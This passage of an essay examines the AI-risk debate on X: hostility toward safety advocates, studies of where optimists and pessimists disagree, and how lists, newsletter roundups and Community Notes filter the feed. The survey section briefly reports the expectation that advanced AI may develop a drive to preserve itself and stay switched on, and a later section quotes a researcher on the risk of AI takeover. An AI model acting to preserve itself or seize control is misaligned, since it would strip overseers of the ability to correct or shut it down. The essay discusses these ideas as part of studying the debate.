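Johnston tried to measure the hostility that followed Coxon's resignation thread. Using AI tools and keyword searches, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. In one, people called effective altruism, a charitable movement that supports much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". In others, they tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time but became much more common right after Coxon's thread.

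Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. But Johnston found that people with no known industry ties also posted heavily, as did a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

Johnston also takes a side in this dispute, having founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to take safety more seriously. That is no reason to dismiss the data, but it makes the choice of sample more important. Johnston searched for attacks on safety advocates, so the collection can show that such attacks became more common among these accounts, but not that accelerationists behave worse than doomers. A search for posts calling accelerationists greedy or reckless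 would probably also find thousands. Comparing the camps would require randomly sampling posts from both and having raters judge them without knowing who wrote them.

The timing is weak evidence of coordination, because a jump in posts after Coxon's thread could come from an organized campaign or from many people reacting separately to the same news. Similar wording would be better evidence. Johnston had used it before, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), which pointed to suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China.

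The nine lines of attack also mix insults with arguments. "Doomer cult" is an insult, but a careful person could believe that liability law is enough, and safety advocates should answer that argument. Counting both as attacks makes the debate look less substantive than it was. Still, much of the debate was about money. Critics accused safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign, and Johnston replied that the accusation applies equally to the critics. Neither accusation, even if true, is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

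### What the camps disagree about

The camps disagree about more than each other's motives. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They had AI models break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, value judgments and definitions. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for clashing premises. The researchers counted a clash as a root disagreement if it did not depend on another clash.

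On existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, 82% of the roughly 9,200 pairs reached incompatible conclusions. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
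| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts, only about a ninth are about values, and the rest are about definitions. For example, Yann LeCun puts the risk from AI close to zero and Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, but both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether people could recover from a serious failure.

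The method has limits. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their check didn't cover the later comparison of the two sides. Speakers may also have reasons they don't give on a podcast. Podcast guests have hours to explain themselves, so the study shows what the camps disagree about under good conditions, and they may argue about other things on X.

The results suggest why short posts work badly for this subject. A typical argument had five premises, and in about three-quarters of cases the speaker left at least one unstated. Speakers stated nine in ten of their factual claims but left out about a third of their claims about causes, the claims on which the two sides disagree most. If people skip these steps in a long interview, they probably skip more in a post. The pessimists' arguments averaged 5.85 premises and the optimists' 5.47, so short posts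 may suit the optimists a little better.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar split in a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The least concerned knew the fewest AI safety concepts, while the most concerned knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. This pattern may not hold beyond the survey.

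Field suggests that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. The survey can't show that this would change minds, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about safety. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and the ten or so safety researchers among them came mostly from a single fellowship program. Field also writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. That figure is doubtful, because a table in the same paper implies that 37% knew at least a little about it.

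The survey also found more overlap than the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" suggest. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Unless many people skipped one of the questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which puts them in neither camp.

So the camps disagree on substance, and evidence could help settle much of the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues warn that these disagreements could harden into conflicts of identity and values, which are much harder to settle with evidence. Neither study can show whether X is speeding that up. LeCun and Yampolskiy have both argued about AI on X as well as on the podcast, so researchers could use the same method to compare what they say in each place.

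## How lists and roundups filter X

Many people who follow the AI debate stay on X but avoid the For You feed. Some pick the accounts they read, and others rely on a newsletter writer to read X for them. Zvi Mowshowitz chooses which accounts to read and publishes what he finds, so that his readers can skip the feed.

### One list, read to the end

Apart from lists, X has three ways to read posts: For You, posts from followed accounts sorted by popularity, and posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Showing the newest first now takes an extra click, which Mowshowitz considers hostile to people who want that order. He wrote in 2026 that he had moved entirely to lists. He tries to see every post on one called "All".

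He used to keep separate lists for AI, economics, politics and sports so that he could think about one subject at a time. Once AI had spread into every subject, keeping them separate was mostly more trouble than it was worth, so he merged his AI list, his list of rationalists (people in and around the LessWrong community) and the accounts he followed.

Before adding an account, he looks through its past posts to judge their average value. Self-promotion, spam, misinformation and political advocacy count against it, though a very useful writer can make up for some of that. He follows only about 300 accounts and thinks 500 might be ideal. Following no longer determines what he reads, and he does it mainly to signal interest and to see people's exchanges with others he follows.

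Mowshowitz blocks readily now that X lets blocked people see the blocker's posts. He blocks people who are rude and have never posted anything useful, or who send him uninteresting AI-written text. He tries not to block anyone mainly for holding opposing views, even if they are fairly obnoxious about it, because that would distort his picture of the debate. The test for adding accounts could still distort it, though, because someone who finds accelerationists' arguments weak will probably also judge their posts to be of low value, and can leave them off the list without blocking anyone.

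Most of this method dates from 2022, but his view of the For You feed has changed more. In 2023 he started sorting 100 posts from it, stopped at 50, and called it useless to him because he had already seen about 70% of it. In 2026 he thinks it has improved, partly because the share of posts from accounts he follows has risen from 27% to 37%. He thinks it may now offer more value per post than his own list for someone who reads lightly and is careful about which posts they like. He still doesn't use it, because he can't read it to the end and would see many posts twice.

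He judges X as a whole more harshly, calling it "way way worse than it could be" and saying it is getting worse, but he also says he couldn't do his job without it. Much of his job is reporting what people say on X, so his reliance on it isn't evidence that an alignment researcher needs it.

Lists are also less independent of X's ranking than they seem. The people on them still write for an audience that mostly uses the For You feed, and some of what they repost or argue with came from that feed.

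### One issue of the roundup

Mowshowitz publishes his main roundup, which combines X posts with other material, every Thursday. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the issue of November 5, has 30 titled sections and opens with four stories, none of which began as an X post. The first was Anthropic's warning, added to the documents for its stock market listing, that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The others were the theft of billions of dollars from the crypto exchange Binance, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that had set off the week's big debate, and an update to OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

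The smaller items that follow mostly did. The first three sections link to nine X posts and only two other pages.

| Item | Where it came from | What Mowshowitz added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's warning about faster progress | Company filing | Called it "highly scary" and said it could happen |
| Cisco's plan for two people to rewrite 98% of its old code within two years | X post | A summary without comment |
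| A European logistics company that says German works councils prevent it from using AI | X post by Ryan Petersen, head of the freight company Flexport | Two more X posts on how slowly companies adopt AI |
| A complaint about usage limits on Grok Bot, and Elon Musk's reply that it cost too much to run | X exchange | "Whoops" |
| New names and limits for Claude subscriptions | A blog | A summary of the changes |

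Mowshowitz put two other posts beside Petersen's. Samuel Hammond wrote that only about half of the Fortune 500 had adopted AI, and Dean Ball wrote that he sometimes meets very large companies that don't use coding agents at all. Mowshowitz usefully noted that Ball works for OpenAI, which sells such agents. Together the three posts suggest that companies are slow to adopt AI. But Petersen's is a secondhand story about an unnamed company, Ball's is an impression, and Hammond's figure appears without a source.

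Mowshowitz disagreed at length with Alexander's essay, but in a separate post. In a June issue, *AI #172*, he included a rebuttal in the roundup itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had argued in an essay that there was enough evidence to reject the idea that sufficiently capable AI would cause mass layoffs. Mowshowitz quoted this, followed by David Manheim's objection that Narayanan was treating what AI can't do yet as something it would never do. Mowshowitz agreed with Manheim, writing that even if AI isn't reducing employment now, that can't rule out mass layoffs once AI is more capable. He granted that many layoffs blamed on AI have other causes.

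Someone who saw only Narayanan's claim would learn of a serious objection but little of the reasoning behind it. The quotation compares knowledge work to a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" without explaining why AI would be unable to do the deciding and delivering, so readers still need the essay to judge the dispute fairly.

### What readers gain and what it costs them

Roundups can correct a misunderstanding that a short post created. When the software company Notion removed Claude for about 12 hours, many people saw the phrase "degraded performance" and concluded that the models were getting worse. Mowshowitz explained in the June issue that Notion had removed Claude because of availability errors.

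Mowshowitz also sometimes pushes back on people who share his fears. In November, the evaluator METR published a report on how fast AI research was accelerating, and many people sharply shortened their forecasts. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the danger was real but thought people had changed their forecasts too much. He told readers to prepare both for a chaotic 2027 and for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

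The roundups also provide a useful archive. They are dated and divided by topic, and they quote posts as well as linking to them. If someone deletes a mistaken post, as Kevin Weil did with his Erdős claim, a roundup that quoted it still has the text. This makes it easier to check later who predicted what.

The most obvious drawback is length. *Who I Follow*, a guide to AI sources by another newsletter writer, puts Mowshowitz first but calls him "staggeringly prolific". He published 11 posts totaling about 97,000 words in the first half of April 2026. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes nearly seven hours, or 27 minutes a day, which is still much less than the several hours a day the guide's writer spends keeping up with AI. The guide recommends skimming Mowshowitz for the most interesting parts, but a skimmer can easily read a striking quotation and miss the paragraph that answers it.

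Readers also depend on one person's judgment and working hours. Mowshowitz had just returned from a vacation when he thanked readers in *AI #196* (2026) for trusting him to curate the news. A week later, in *AI #197* (2026), he was still behind and postponed his coverage of a Center for AI Safety paper that proposed designing AI systems so that nobody would have grounds to grant them rights. He had already called the approach "extremely terrible" and said the negative reactions were deserved. His introduction linked to two X posts about the paper but not to the paper itself, so readers got his verdict and the reactions on X a week before his analysis.

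No study has measured how often Mowshowitz's roundups are wrong, but he has made mistakes. In 2023 he published a long post that assumed X's For You feed would soon exclude all accounts that didn't pay, including those the user followed. Musk then said he had forgotten to mention that followed accounts would stay. Mowshowitz withdrew the post within hours and replaced it with a heavily revised version. One reader admired the speed but said that big mistakes remained. Mowshowitz asked what they were, but the reader didn't list them.

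A complaint from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was harder to resolve. Mowshowitz had written about a podcast interview with Sutton, who replied on X that the post misinterpreted him too badly to take seriously. Sutton said he was partly to blame because he had been unclear. Mowshowitz reported the complaint in *AI #136*, but he couldn't correct the post because Sutton hadn't said what was wrong with it.

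Commenters catch some smaller problems. After Mowshowitz joked in a roundup about whether Russia has top AI executives, a commenter on *AI #144* pointed to Sberbank, a large bank with a well-funded AI business. Under *AI #146*, a reader reported that a link about one model led to an X post about another. A second reader thought Mowshowitz had done this deliberately to point to a particular branch of a thread. If so, the link was correct but still confused at least one careful reader.

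Scott Alexander doesn't independently check every link in his Astral Codex Ten roundups. In *Links For February 2026* (2026), he estimates that commenters find evidence against about two or three links in each post. He corrects these as he sees them and highlights the important corrections later. The true number of errors is probably higher, since commenters can't catch everything. Anyone who reads the post only on the first day also misses any later corrections.

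Roundups also carry X's choice of topics to people who don't use X. Mowshowitz complains in *AI #161 Part 2* that arguments about AI hardly change, especially once someone says "pause", while AI's abilities change a great deal. He covers the arguments anyway. Newsletter readers avoid most of the insults but still spend time on whatever people on X fought about that week.

### When many readers share one source

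If many people rely on the same newsletter, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose that n people each estimate the chance of some event. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

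n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 readers the formula gives:

| Assumed correlation r | Independent opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between readers' errors, r, is 0.3, 100 readers count as about three independent ones. A million readers would hardly count for more, because the limit is 1/r, or about 3.3. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the real correlation among Mowshowitz's readers could be higher or lower. People who get their news from For You also share errors, since many of them see the same viral posts.

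A newsletter can make a group's average judgment less accurate even while making each reader more accurate. Suppose it halves the average squared error of each of 100 readers but raises the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.1 to 0.3. The squared error of the group's average goes up by about 40%. These numbers are also made up, but they show why a field can become less accurate as a group when everyone in it adopts the best single source.

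Reading a second source helps if it makes different mistakes. In the June issue, Mowshowitz wrote that American models were far ahead of Chinese ones and that benchmarks, if anything, understated the gap. The only two people he quoted on this agreed with him. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* gave the Chinese company DeepSeek's own estimate that its new model was three to six months behind the leaders. DeepSeek has an interest in making the gap look small, but someone who read both newsletters would know that people disagree about its size.

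### Other ways to filter X

One LessWrong user blocked X's home page on weekdays, though they could still open threads and reply, and built an app that collects every X post cited in their favorite newsletters. They had previously checked the For You feed every day, and at least once a week they found something useful that they would probably have missed otherwise. They rarely missed a big story but guessed that they missed several smaller things a week that they would have liked to know. The app made them comfortable with blocking the feed more often, though they noted that it only repackages the newsletter writers' choices. It therefore doesn't reduce shared errors unless the newsletters differ a lot.

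They would have preferred an AI model that picked posts to suit their interests, but X charged $100 a month for access to about 300 posts a day. In February 2026 X began charging half a cent per post, which lowers the cost of 300 posts a day to about $45 a month. Mowshowitz estimates that processing his whole feed this way might cost tens of dollars a day. Some researchers could afford that, and personal filters would make their errors less alike than a shared newsletter does, unless they all gave the same model similar instructions.

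Another user proposed the simpler method of keeping a document with links to the accounts worth reading and checking each one once a day. Mowshowitz asked how this differed from a list, which also shows posts from chosen accounts, newest first. The user didn't know what a list was but suspected X would find a way to steer people from it back to the feed.

Slower newsletters save more time by leaving most things out. Transformer's weekly issue on GPT-5.5 opens with three short news items and one big story. Jack Clark's *Import AI 482* starts from research papers, the first of which presents a Chinese benchmark for software that runs on Huawei's chips. A paper like that could easily go unnoticed on X. However, Clark works for Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject, and this matters for readers who use Import AI to escape one writer's bias.

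Selective newsletters only help people who read them. The LessWrong user with the app subscribed to so many that they found opening the folder overwhelming, and they often skipped even the ones they considered essential. They had also seen people in AI safety, including leaders of the field, learn of important papers and facts months or years later than those people would have liked. A newsletter being a few days slower than X matters little compared with delays that long.

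Community Notes, X's own correction system, works on individual posts. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and others rate the notes. X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful, so one camp can't get a note shown just by outnumbering the other. The system suits errors like Weil's, because people who disagree about AI can still agree on what an "open" Erdős problem is. It is much less useful for forecasts about extinction, because the two sides would rarely approve the same note.

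The system may also require agreement between the wrong groups. It infers who usually disagrees from how people rated earlier notes, many of which concern party politics. Both parties contain people who fear advanced AI and people who dismiss that fear, so a note could win agreement from left and right even if only one side of the AI debate accepts it.

A note also takes time to write and rate, so many people see the post before the note appears. Musk announced in July 2026 that X would send the note to users who had interacted with the post before the correction, which Mowshowitz called a good idea. But if interacting means liking, replying or reposting, most readers won't be sent the note, since even a post as popular as Coxon's gets few likes relative to its views.
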